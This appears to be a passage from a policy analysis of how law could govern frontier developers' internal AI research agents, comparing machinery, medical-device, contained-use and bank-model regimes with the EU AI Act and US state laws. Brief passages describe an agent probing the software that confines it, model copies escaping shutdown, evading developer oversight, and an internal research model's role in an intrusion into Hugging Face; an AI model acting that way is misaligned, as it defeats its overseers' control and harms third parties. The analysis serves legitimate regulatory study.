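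The ECB gave banks between 12 and 18 months to make repairs in more than 40% of its binding orders, and less than a year in only a quarter. Where a defect made a bank's capital requirement too low, the ECB acted at once, for example by limiting the model's use or requiring a more cautious calculation.

A bank only has to notify the ECB of a minor change to its model, but it needs permission for a material one. Until 1 October 2026, it often had to run its old and new models side by side while it waited for permission. Since then, it can usually start using a changed credit-risk model soon after submitting a complete application, provided its internal control function credibly confirms that the new version complies. In sensitive cases, the ECB can still insist on investigating first.

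If the changed model produces lower risk weights, the ECB guards against mistakes by applying a floor at 98% of the current weights until it has investigated on site. Suppose the bank with the €10 billion mortgage book revises its model and the weight falls from 25% to 22%. The bank can use the new model, but its weight for capital purposes can fall only to 24.5%, so it initially saves €4 million of capital instead of €24 million. If the bank extends a model to new portfolios, the floor is the full current weight. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has also narrowed the definition of a material change, so routine maintenance will generally require only notification.

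American supervisors have moved towards lighter guidance for a broader group of bank models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other federal agencies in April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011. It describes good practice, which includes validating a model before first use, having independent experts challenge it, keeping an inventory of models and monitoring results. If a bank has an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

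The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. It also leaves out generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should apply their own risk management to such systems. The newest US guidance on internal models therefore gives little direction on the kind of system a frontier developer uses for research.

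### The four regimes side by side

| | Machinery for own use | Devices made in a hospital | Contained use of micro-organisms | Banks' capital models in the euro area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the duty | First use for real work | Making and using a device within a health institution | Starting work in new premises, then each project according to its class | Using an internal model to calculate capital |
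| Before first use | Risk assessment, technical file, declaration and CE marking; a notified body for some types | Safety requirements, documentation and a public declaration; no outside approval | Notification; written consent for classes 3 and 4 | The supervisor's permission |
| What the authority may see | Relevant parts of the file on a reasoned request; the premises where justified | Information on request; the institution during an inspection | Notifications and assessments; the premises during an inspection | The model, its data and its documentation, including on site |
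| What a change requires | A new assessment if the modification is substantial | Up-to-date documentation and a justification on request | Prompt notice if the risk could change significantly; consent to move up to class 3 or 4 | Permission if material, often with the full check after use begins; otherwise notice |
| What is exempt | Machines specially built for research and temporary laboratory use | Qualifying devices, from most of the Regulation; none made on an industrial scale | Listed techniques and organisms; no general research exemption | Banks that use standard weights need no permission |

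### How far the comparison with AI holds

The trigger for legal duties is the part of these regimes that transfers best to AI. All four impose duties without a sale, so an AI law could do the same. Deciding when first use happens is harder for an AI research agent than for a robot, because staff run a model many times in training and tests before they come to rely on it. Contained-use law avoids this problem by covering the creation of an organism as well as its later use. An AI law on that pattern would apply to an agent that was helping to build the next model, whether the work was called development or deployment. It would also cover many harmless experiments, for which it would need requirements as light as those for class 1 in contained-use law.

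The harm that machinery causes is a poor guide to the harm that AI systems can cause. A robot arm can injure only people within its reach, engineers know how to fence it off, and harmonised standards cover many of its hazards. An AI agent with network access can do damage on another continent, and distance did not protect Hugging Face from OpenAI's models in July 2026.

Micro-organisms are a closer match, since they multiply and cross borders, but they are much easier to contain. Bacteria can do useful work in a sealed tank, whereas a research agent needs access to code, chips and other systems, and each permission that makes it more useful is also a possible way out. A laboratory can test whether its filters hold back a virus, but a capable agent, unlike a virus, might look for flaws in the software that confines it. People or software with the right access can also copy a model, so shutting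 down one computer doesn't show that every copy is gone. The Directive's principle of matching protection to risk is worth borrowing, but its specific barriers have no ready equivalent for AI.

The risk classes are also difficult to copy. Scientists classify modified organisms partly by using lists of natural ones, which reflect experience of the diseases they cause, and AI has no settled list of this kind. In doubtful cases, the Directive requires the stricter protection until evidence justifies less. This rule was written for incomplete knowledge and could work for AI, but applied literally it might put almost every frontier system in the top class, including an assistant that only answers questions about company data. A regulator could reduce that problem by classifying systems partly by their permissions, which are easier to establish than their abilities.

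A 90-day wait for consent would work badly for systems that change every week, because a developer could make a dozen updates before hearing back about the first. The ECB's new procedure looks more promising. An AI version might let a developer use an updated agent immediately but withhold any new permissions until someone outside the team had examined it. Medical-device law may develop another option, as the Commission's 2025 proposal would let a manufacturer and its notified body agree in advance on how to handle certain changes to a certified device. Such an agreement would suit routine retraining better than an unpredicted new ability.

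But the ECB relaxed its procedure only after years of intensive inspection. It says it is more confident partly because of the 2016–2021 review, which improved the models and the banks' internal controls. AI regulators have no comparable record of on-site investigations at frontier developers. If they copied the fast procedure without doing such inspections first, they would be relying on internal checks that few outsiders have tested.

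Banking also shows how difficult it is to validate predictions about rare events. Loans to large companies and other banks seldom default, which leaves little data for checking a model. In the ECB's review, 96% of the investigations of models for such loans produced at least one high-severity finding on the estimates of how often borrowers default or how much the bank then loses. Supervisors often responded by limiting the model's use. The worst failures of an AI agent should be rare too, so a long run of successful tasks would be weak evidence that they won't happen. Limiting what a system may do while evidence is thin would therefore suit AI as well. A bank can also hold extra capital against a model it distrusts, but this safeguard transfers poorly to AI because money set aside cannot bring back a stolen or escaped model.

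The hospital exemption is the most explicit allowance for own use, but it is the least suitable precedent for frontier developers. It is justified by patient care, a need that the market does not meet, and small-scale production, whereas a frontier developer is usually a commercial company and can run thousands of copies of one model. Some of its conditions would still be useful. Regulators could require a developer to publish a declaration that an internal system exists and to record why a model it has already released would not do the job. The rule on remote services would also be useful, because a company that kept its best model to itself and sold only the results would lose any lighter treatment for own use.

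One practical advantage for an AI regulator is that it would have few firms to supervise. The ECB and national supervisors needed about five years to investigate models at 65 banks, and far fewer companies train frontier models. Each investigation would still need people who understood the systems and had a legal right to enter the companies and examine them. In the United States, that right raises constitutional questions.

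## Deciding whether the EU AI Act reaches an internal system

The EU AI Act probably covers a research agent that a frontier developer's own staff use in the EU, even if the developer never sells it. But the Act's rules on AI systems require little of such an agent. The heavier duties, on systemic risk, concern the general-purpose AI model inside the agent. Whether they apply to a model used only inside the company depends mainly on a few sentences in the Act's preamble.

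A lawyer can decide whether the Act reaches an internal system by checking first whether an AI system is in service in the EU, then whether a general-purpose model is on the EU market, and then whether a research exclusion applies.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU regulation, amended the Act in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows a new definition of "safety component" and other changes, but none to the wording on own use, placing on the market or the research exclusions in Article 2. Lawyers' 2025 commentary on that wording therefore still applies to the text in force, the consolidated version of 27 July 2026.

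### Step one: is an AI system in service in the EU?

A model becomes an AI system only when a developer adds other components, such as a user interface. An agent that takes instructions from staff and can run code is clearly an AI system.

Under Article 3(3), a provider is anyone who develops an AI system and either places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark. Article 3(11) defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer or "for own use in the Union" (reproduced from the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

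A developer that gives an agent to engineers in its EU office for real work seems to fit this definition. The developer could object that "supply" normally involves two parties. Pistillo reads the word as "making available", which seems right, because otherwise nobody could supply a system for their own use. Pistillo considers the meaning of "in the Union" unclear. For example, an agent might run on servers in Oregon while an engineer in Munich gives it instructions.

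The use must also match the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines by reference to instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. An internal agent has no sales materials, but Pistillo argues that internal use is its intended purpose if the provider means to use it that way.

The Act could also apply under two other points of Article 2(1). Point (b) covers deployers established or located in the EU, wherever the system comes from, so a foreign developer's EU office might count as a deployer. Point (c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output "is used in the Union".

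Pistillo also considers whether internal use could amount to placing a system on the market. The Commission's Blue Guide describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and EU Regulation 2023/1115 extends a similar phrase to use in a trader's own business. But Pistillo concedes that this reading strains the ordinary meaning of "market". It would also leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service, and it is unnecessary for systems because Article 3(11) already mentions own use.

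### Why coverage as a system changes little

A developer whose agent passes step one has some light duties. It must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the Digital Omnibus, softened this duty, which previously required developers to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. Transparency duties have also applied since 2 August 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, providers must let users know that they are dealing with AI and must mark generated content so that machines can identify it. These duties might apply to an agent that writes reports for staff, but they do not address the risk that an agent escapes or sabotages an experiment.

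The Act imposes serious requirements on a system only if its use is prohibited or high-risk. An agent that writes code, launches training runs and analyses the results ordinarily falls into neither category. One high-risk category covers AI connected with products that have their own EU safety laws, including AI that serves as a safety component. According to the amending regulation, a system has no safety function if it is meant solely for purposes such as automation or performance optimisation, as most research agents are. An agent that monitors other agents for dangerous behaviour is closer to a safety component, but software in an AI laboratory is not usually part of a product such as a lift or a medical device.

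The other high-risk category is a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment and the evaluation of workers. The company's research agent could fall into this category if it ranked job applicants or scored engineers' performance. Dividing the work among several agents would probably not avoid this. Slaughter and May report that the Commission's draft guidelines treat a combination of AI systems as a single system for high-risk classification. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that the draft extends this approach to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

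Prohibited uses are further from a research agent's normal work, with one possible exception. The Digital Omnibus bans putting a system into service if it foreseeably and reproducibly generates sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. Some developers internally use "helpful-only" models, which have had such safeguards removed. Putting a helpful-only image generator into service could therefore be illegal even inside the company, although the regulation does not stop developers from building the technical capability.

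### Step two: is a general-purpose model on the market?

The duties on systemic risk are much more relevant to a research agent. A provider must evaluate its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Pistillo notes that the EU's Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. A developer following the code would therefore have to test a covered internal model for the ability that makes it useful as a research agent.

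A frontier model easily meets the Act's technical definitions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). If training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk.

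It is difficult to determine whether internal use triggers the EU AI Act. Article 2(1)(a) applies to providers "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems", but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. A developer can argue that the legislators deliberately left out own use for models, since they included it for systems.

The Commission's counter-argument starts from Recital 97. A recital is a numbered paragraph in the preamble that explains the articles. This one, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97* sets out in full, deals with a provider that builds its own model into its own AI system. Once the provider makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Because putting into service includes own use, the argument runs as follows:

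1. The developer builds its model into a research agent, which is an AI system.
2. Staff in the EU start using the agent for real work, so the developer has put the system into service.
3. Under Recital 97, the model inside now counts as placed on the market.
4. The duties on general-purpose models apply to it, including those on systemic risk if it is powerful enough.

Pistillo points out that this link would bring almost every important internal use at a frontier developer under the Act's rules. A model cannot automate research until somebody connects it to computing power, code and other tools, which turns it into a system. A model that was not part of a system in service would stay outside the rules until its release, but it could do little research.

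The Act may cover some internal models because a version of the same model is already on the EU market. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, the European Commission wrote that different stages of a model's development are not different models. If a developer sells a model in the EU and gives its own engineers a version with further training, the two may therefore be the same model.

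If a developer plans to release a model, some duties start before the launch. The Commission's examples are documenting the training, assessing systemic risk, and notifying the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the computing threshold or it becomes known that it will. It is hardest to decide whether the Act covers an entirely new model that the company intends to use only internally.

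The Commission promised to say more about duties during development. Its 2025 guidelines have a section on a model's lifecycle, but *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final versions by the law firm Orrick, found no significant explanation of how the duties apply before a model reaches the market.

### The exception for internal processes

Recital 97 also contains an exception to the duties on models. They do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons.

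Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025), a law firm's note for clients, gives two examples of internal models. In the first, a financial company builds a model that recommends investments. Only its staff use the model, but the company's service to clients depends on it, so Weil treats the model as placed on the market. In the second, another company's model helps employees draft internal reports and summarise their work, and Weil considers it outside the Act.

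A research agent falls between these examples. It doesn't serve customers, but its work becomes part of the next model they buy. A developer could argue that the agent was useful but not essential, because human engineers would have built the same model more slowly. That argument was strong when AI did a small part of the work. It is weaker for Anthropic, where Claude led about a quarter of the measured research and development in August 2026, and it would be very weak for a developer that could no longer ship a product on time without its agents.

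The condition about people's rights could also rule out the exception. An agent that studies how customers use a chatbot may process their conversations, and one that filters training data may handle personal information about millions of people. A company could avoid this problem by restricting the agent to code and synthetic data, but that would make it less useful.

The exception may not be available for frontier models, because the next sentence of the recital provides that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations under this Regulation". In its questions and answers, the Commission treated this as a third condition, so a provider can rely on the exception only if its model does not have systemic risk. On that reading, the exception can cover a small company's report-drafting model but never a frontier model.

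The Commission has the better reading of the sentence, because the word "always" comes straight after an exception for internal use and would add very little if that exception still covered the most powerful models. The developer's best reply is that "relevant obligations" could mean the obligations that apply to a model already on the market, in which case the sentence would not decide which models are on the market.

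The European Commission's *General FAQ*, which accompanies the 2025 guidelines, counts use in internal processes as placing on the market if the processes are essential to a product or service for others, or affect people's rights in the EU, but it does not mention the systemic-risk condition there. This may be a shorter summary, but a developer could present it as a retreat from the earlier position.

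### How much weight a recital can bear

Recitals help courts to interpret a law but do not have the force of its articles. Pistillo cites C-215/88, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that a recital may clarify the meaning of a rule. Pistillo also cites other judgments, going back to C-162/97 in 1998, for the point that a recital cannot override the articles. So the argument that relies on Recital 97 can hold if the recital explains what "placing on the market" means, but should fail if the recital adds a trigger that the articles leave out.

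The recital fits naturally when a company sells an app with its model inside, because customers receive the use of the model even if they never buy it separately. It fits less well when a company only uses the model itself. Article 3(10) defines making available on the market as a commercial supply "on the Union market", for distribution or use. A developer can reasonably argue that its own engineers are not a market. The Commission can answer that the definition includes use as well as distribution, requires no payment, and could cover a tool that a company uses in its business.

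The developer has the better argument on the article's wording alone, but the recital weakens it. The recital's exception for internal processes would be pointless if internal use could never count as placing on the market, so the legislators evidently thought that some internal use did.

The Act's purpose also favours covering internal systems. Pistillo argues that it would be odd to cover an internal system built on a narrow, weaker model while leaving out the general-purpose models that can do the most damage. Recital 110 mentions risks from models that train other models, and Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale. An internal research agent also shapes the company's later products, which have a value chain. This answers a possible objection from developers that the Act defines systemic risk as something that can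 spread "across the value chain", and that a model without customers has no value chain.

Weil's general answer is that the Act does not apply to internal models. But Weil accepts that a company can become a provider through internal use alone if either condition of the exception fails, which brings its position closer to Pistillo's. Its note does not discuss the sentence on systemic risk, probably because it addresses companies in general, few of which train models that pose such risk. The note is sound advice for a firm with a report-drafting tool, but a frontier developer should not rely on it.

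In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. The September 2026 Lawfare article begins with the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems that July. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. The incident weakens any claim that only released models can affect the public, though whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion under the Act is a separate question.

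### Step three: does a research exclusion apply?

The Act contains three exclusions for research, and a developer might invoke any of them for an internal agent.

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models from the whole Act if the developer made them and put them into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this narrowly, to mean that the developer must have built the system specifically for science and use it for nothing else. An agent based on a general-purpose model that also writes product code fails both tests. Recital 25 supports this reading because it keeps any other AI system within the Act, even one used for research.

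Recital 109 suggests relief from the duties on general-purpose models for people who "develop or use" models for scientific research, so research use might be enough even if the developer built the model for something else. Pistillo rejects this reading because a recital cannot change the conditions in an article. A regulator that makes the same argument also has to explain why it relies so heavily on Recital 97.

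A purpose-built scientific tool may contain a general-purpose model. Because Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", Pistillo leaves open whether the tool could be exempt while the model is not.

Unlike the laboratory exemption in machinery law, Article 2(6) does not require temporary use. But it refers to why the developer put the system into service, whereas the machinery exemption refers only to what a machine was designed for. This makes it harder to justify moving an exempt prototype into production, although a developer could still argue that only the system's first use counts and that this use was purely scientific.

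Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity "regarding" a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. It does not exclude the use of a system already in service, even to develop a new one. If an agent in service trains its successor, the exclusion can cover the development of the successor but not the use of the agent to train it.

Even before deployment, the Act's exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which Article 3(57) defines as temporary testing outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. A developer therefore can't assume that calling the first three months of real work a "pilot" keeps an agent outside the Act. The exclusion may also cover only some stages of building a model. Pistillo lists planning, the initial large-scale training and later refinement as candidates, but it is unclear which of them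 count.

Article 3(63) may give the developer its strongest argument. It defines a general-purpose AI model but excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Unlike Article 2(6), it does not require the research to be scientific or to be the only purpose. Read literally, the exclusion could cover a model used throughout its life for AI research inside the company, which would then never count as general-purpose, however capable it was.

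This objection has two good answers. Recital 97 limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, so it would not cover a model that also helps the legal department. More importantly, the exclusion ends when the model is placed on the market. Recital 97 says a model should count as placed on the market when its developer puts its own system containing the model into service. If that rule applies, the exclusion ends when the developer puts the agent into service in the EU. If it does not, the exclusion might never end, but the duties on models would not apply in any case because they also depend on the model being placed on the market.

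The Commission's guidelines give a small clue about the kind of research it has in mind. When it chose its computing threshold, it set aside several smaller models as unrepresentative of those the Act should cover, because academic groups and non-profit organisations had trained them only for research. A commercial frontier developer is very different from these organisations.

### What chemicals law adds

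The Act does not define scientific research. Recital 25 distinguishes it from "product-oriented" research, which loses its exemption once the resulting system goes into service. Pistillo looks for the line between the two in REACH, the EU's main regulation on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction.

Under REACH, scientific research means experimentation, analysis or research under controlled conditions using less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research means scientific development related to a product or to the further development of a substance. In its guidance, the European Chemicals Agency classes laboratory experiments as scientific research, and scaling up a production process in a pilot plant as product-oriented research.

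Pistillo draws two tests from this, scale and purpose, and applies them to AI. Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model produces its answers, looks scientific. OpenAI, for example, trained models with a design similar to the old GPT-2 and forced most of their internal connections to zero, which made their calculations easier to follow. Work with "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it, also looks scientific. Finding ways to use chips more efficiently or to fix weaknesses in current products looks product-oriented, as does most of what frontier developers want from research agents.

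The comparison is useful, but neither test applies directly to AI. AI has no equivalent of the one-tonne limit. A regulator could set a limit on computing power, but the Act does not provide one for this purpose, and large projects can still be pure science. Pistillo cites the Large Hadron Collider as a counterexample, where one paper on the Higgs boson had around 3,000 authors. Scientific research also has a broader meaning in EU data-protection law, which includes technological development and privately funded work.

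A system's purpose is hard to judge because research results can end up in products. An agent might discover a new way for models to learn while doing pure research, and the company might use it in its next product a month later. A chemist's findings can also become products, but in AI the same team may do both the research and the product development with the same code.

According to Pistillo, REACH exempts scientific research from some of its obligations and restrictions, while Article 2(6) exempts it from the entire AI Act. A court might therefore read the AI Act's exemption more narrowly than the one in REACH, which is a further reason for caution. Interoperable Europe, an EU website on digital public services, reports that stakeholders have asked for more detailed guidance on the research exemptions, particularly for pre-clinical research and the development of medical products.

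### One agent, four variants

Suppose a company in California trains a new model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and decides never to release it. It builds the model into an agent that writes training code, runs experiments and recommends improvements to the company's products. The outcome depends on where people use the agent and its work:

| Variant | Rules on AI systems | Duties on systemic risk |
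|---|---|---|
| Only staff in California use the agent | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| Staff in Dublin can use it too | Apply | Probably apply, but the point is open |
| Staff in California send its outputs to Dublin | Apply | Probably do not apply |
| Staff in both places use a version built solely for interpretability research | Probably do not apply | Probably do not apply if the model was also built for that purpose |

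**If only staff in California use the agent**, the company has not put it into service in the EU and has no deployer there. The analysis becomes harder if the agent's work reaches the EU. If the company later sells an improved chatbot in Europe, it has separate duties for that chatbot's model. Code that the agent wrote might also run in the European service, and a regulator could call that code an output used in the EU. Calling the whole new model an output is less natural, since Recital 12 describes outputs as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

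**Staff in Dublin can also use the agent.** The better reading of Article 3(11) is that this is own use in the EU, even if the servers stay in California. If the Dublin engineers work for a separate Irish subsidiary, the company's position is weaker because it has supplied the agent to another legal entity. Once the agent is put into service, Recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market. The company would have difficulty relying on the exception for internal processes, since the agent improves its products and the model has systemic risk. Article 2(6) does not help because the research is product-oriented, and Article 2(8) stopped applying when staff began using the agent for real work. The company's remaining defence is that an article requiring a "market" cannot cover use by its own staff, whatever the recital provides.

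If an engineer in California asks the company's internal AI agent for a better training method and emails the result to colleagues in Dublin, who use it, the wording of Article 2(1)(c) covers this. Slaughter and May explain that the provision was meant partly to stop companies from sending EU data abroad for processing and bringing back the results, but could apply much more widely. The Commission's transparency guidelines, which the firm quotes, suggest that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" downstream use should not be enough by itself to trigger the transparency obligations. The company could not easily use this argument, because its engineer sent the email on purpose.

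The duties on systemic risk probably do not apply, however. Article 2(1)(c) refers to AI systems, not general-purpose models. A model can count as placed on the market through a system built on it, but only if that system is on the market or in service. Putting a system into service for own use must happen in the EU, and this one was first used in California. A developer could therefore let its Dublin staff benefit from an agent while keeping the model outside the most important rules, as long as only colleagues abroad operated it. The Commission might reply that the model was essential to services the developer sells in the EU, but the Commission's FAQ still defines placing on the market as first availability "on the Union market".

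In a version built solely for interpretability research, the company trains a separate, small model whose connections researchers can trace, and builds an agent that only runs experiments on it. Both fit the scientific research exemption in Article 2(6) well. The exemption also covers their output, so sending the findings to Dublin does not by itself make the Act apply. The answer is less certain if the company gives the interpretability agent its large general-purpose model. The agent may still qualify, but the company did not develop that model specifically for science. Either version could lose the exemption if the product team started to use it for routine debugging.

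### What is settled and what a court would have to decide

The Act can clearly apply to developers outside the EU, and putting an AI system into service clearly includes own use. Article 2(6) clearly does not exempt everything a research department does. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2026. The dispute over whether the Act reaches internal systems could go to the Court of Justice if a developer challenged a fine or a demand for information from the AI Office.

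The court would first have to decide whether a company can place a model on the market by using it internally. If it held that Recital 97 cannot extend the articles to internal use, the duties on systemic risk would not apply to a model that was never released, and the exception for internal processes would no longer matter. If it held that Recital 97 can do this, it would have to decide whether models with systemic risk can ever benefit from that exception. The court would need to decide when a research agent becomes essential to a company's products only if such models can benefit.

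The court might also have to define use "in the Union" for software on foreign servers, and draw the line between scientific and product-oriented research. The Commission could clarify its view on all these points in new guidelines, but the court would not have to follow them. The EU's legislators could settle the main question more securely by adding "or putting into service" to the part of Article 2(1)(a) on general-purpose models, and by extending the definition in Article 3(11), which currently covers only systems, to models.

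## What the US state laws that name internal use require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that expressly cover a frontier developer's internal use of its own models, so nobody there has to argue, as in the EU, that use by a company's own staff places a model on the market. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state confidential summaries of any assessments they make of that risk. But none of the laws requires state approval before staff start using a model, and none defines "extensively internally", the phrase that determines when a company should review the risks.

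California enacted the first of these laws, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The other two states copied much of its wording.

### Whom SB 53 covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in a database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general AI model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The count includes any training the developer later adds to an earlier model, so a company can't bring a research agent below the threshold by counting only the last round of training. The definition does not mention smaller models that a company trains separately on a frontier model's answers, and these might fall outside the law.

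A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or who has started training one and intends to use enough computing power for it to qualify. A company can therefore come under the law before it finishes the model.

The duties on internal use apply only to a "large frontier developer", which had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. This test can exclude developers that deploy their models only internally. For example, a laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors, trained a frontier model and used it only to build a better one would have no revenue, so it would not need a framework or have to file summaries. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and could not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A research subsidiary of a rich technology group would be subject to all these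 duties, because the group's revenue counts.

According to the law's findings, the legislature wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". Revenue is a poor sign of size for a company that uses its models only internally, though a reasonable one for a company that sells them.

### How internal use enters the law

Under SB 53, a company deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. Giving the model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count. A company's own engineers are not third parties on any ordinary reading, so internal use is not deployment under this law. A developer has to publish a transparency report on a model only when it deploys the model, so it does not have to publish one for a model it uses only internally.

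The law covers internal use through its definition of catastrophic risk instead. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
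- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A large frontier developer must publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document setting out its approach to such risks. Three of the ten topics it must cover directly concern internal use. The company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a frontier model or to "use it extensively internally". It must also describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Finally, it must describe how it protects unreleased models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders.

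SB 53 requires the company to write, publish and comply with the framework, but does not prescribe any particular test or safeguard. A company that promises two weeks of testing before any internal launch breaks the law if it skips the tests, whereas a short meeting might be enough for a company that promises only that managers will consider the risks. Precise commitments therefore increase a company's legal exposure, which gives its lawyers a reason to remove them. The company must review the framework at least once a year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

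The other duty is to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of "any assessment" the company makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing. Because of the word "any", a company that assessed nothing in the last quarter has nothing to summarise, unless its own framework had promised an assessment.

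Late amendments removed assessments of internal use from what companies had to disclose publicly and made the summaries to the office confidential, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment to it on 27 March 2026. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the amendment brought the Act closer to California's SB 53 and gave a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds and definition of deployment as SB 53. It requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, whereas SB 53 requires only a description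 of how the company "approaches" it. The stronger wording would make a one-line policy on internal use harder to defend.

Illinois followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in 2026. It imposes the same duties on internal use and also requires a yearly outside audit.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Registration: trigger** | No registration | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model at least partly in the state | The same |
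| **Recipient and frequency** | – | The new office; every two years, and after a transfer of ownership or a material change | The state's emergency management agency; every year, and after the same events |
| **Framework: trigger** | Being a large frontier developer | The same, but only for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Being a large frontier developer |
| **Recipient and frequency** | The public; reviewed at least yearly | The same | The same |
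| **Internal-use summary: trigger** | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | The same |
| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | The new office | The emergency management agency |
| **Frequency** | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the office agrees to | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the agency agrees to |
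| **Start** | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer may not develop or train a frontier model until it has registered by filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. No other requirement in the three laws applies this early, and it applies whether or not the developer sells or uses the model. The statement has to identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, but not its models, so the regulator does not learn from it which models the company runs internally.

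The development trigger will probably change little in practice. A company has to register if it deploys any frontier model in the state, and almost any company that earns $500 million from frontier AI will have customers in New York and Illinois. The trigger matters mainly for a research laboratory that sells nothing but belongs to a large corporate group.

New York's law also has a geographical gap, because it applies only to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. The law clearly covers a released model with customers in Manhattan, but it does not cover a model that a Californian company trains and uses only in California, even if the company has registered in New York because of its other products. If one engineer in the company's New York office started running that internal model, the company would find it much harder to argue that the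 model does not operate "in part" there.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out that this limit could help the Act survive in court. Judges can strike down a state law under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts how much states may burden interstate trade. SB 53 has no such limit, so it covers more internal models but may be easier to challenge.

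The start date of the Illinois summaries is slightly unclear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that the framework and audit duties begin a year later. The clause on internal-use summaries has no date of its own, so it most naturally applies from 2027. A company that already assesses internal use under its Californian framework would then have assessments to summarise and send.

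### What "extensively" leaves open

Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish how it reviews its assessments and safeguards as part of the decision to use a model "extensively internally", but the law does not define those words. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March, and ten testers try it for three weeks. In April, a research team of 40 starts using it every day to write code and launch training runs. In June, the company gives it to all 2,000 of its engineers. Without a definition, it is unclear which of these uses is extensive enough to require the review.

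Use by **ten testers** is probably not extensive, especially if they work in a closed environment and the company does not rely on any of the results. But the number of people is a poor guide to how extensive the use is. At OpenAI's recent average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, ten testers would direct 57 agent workdays every day, and they could run far more.

If the model's only users are one research team of 40 people, the company can argue that they are 2% of its engineers and that "extensively" normally refers to breadth. It can add that the legislature wrote "internal use" without that qualifier elsewhere in the same section, so "extensively" must exclude some internal use. The state could answer that extent also includes how much work the model does and how much it can access. The team may use more computing power than all the other engineers together, and it has given the model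 access to the code that trains its successor. The law also lists extensive use alongside deployment as a decision that calls for a review, which suggests that the legislature cared about the risks as well as the number of users. The state has the better argument, but a court could reasonably accept the company's.

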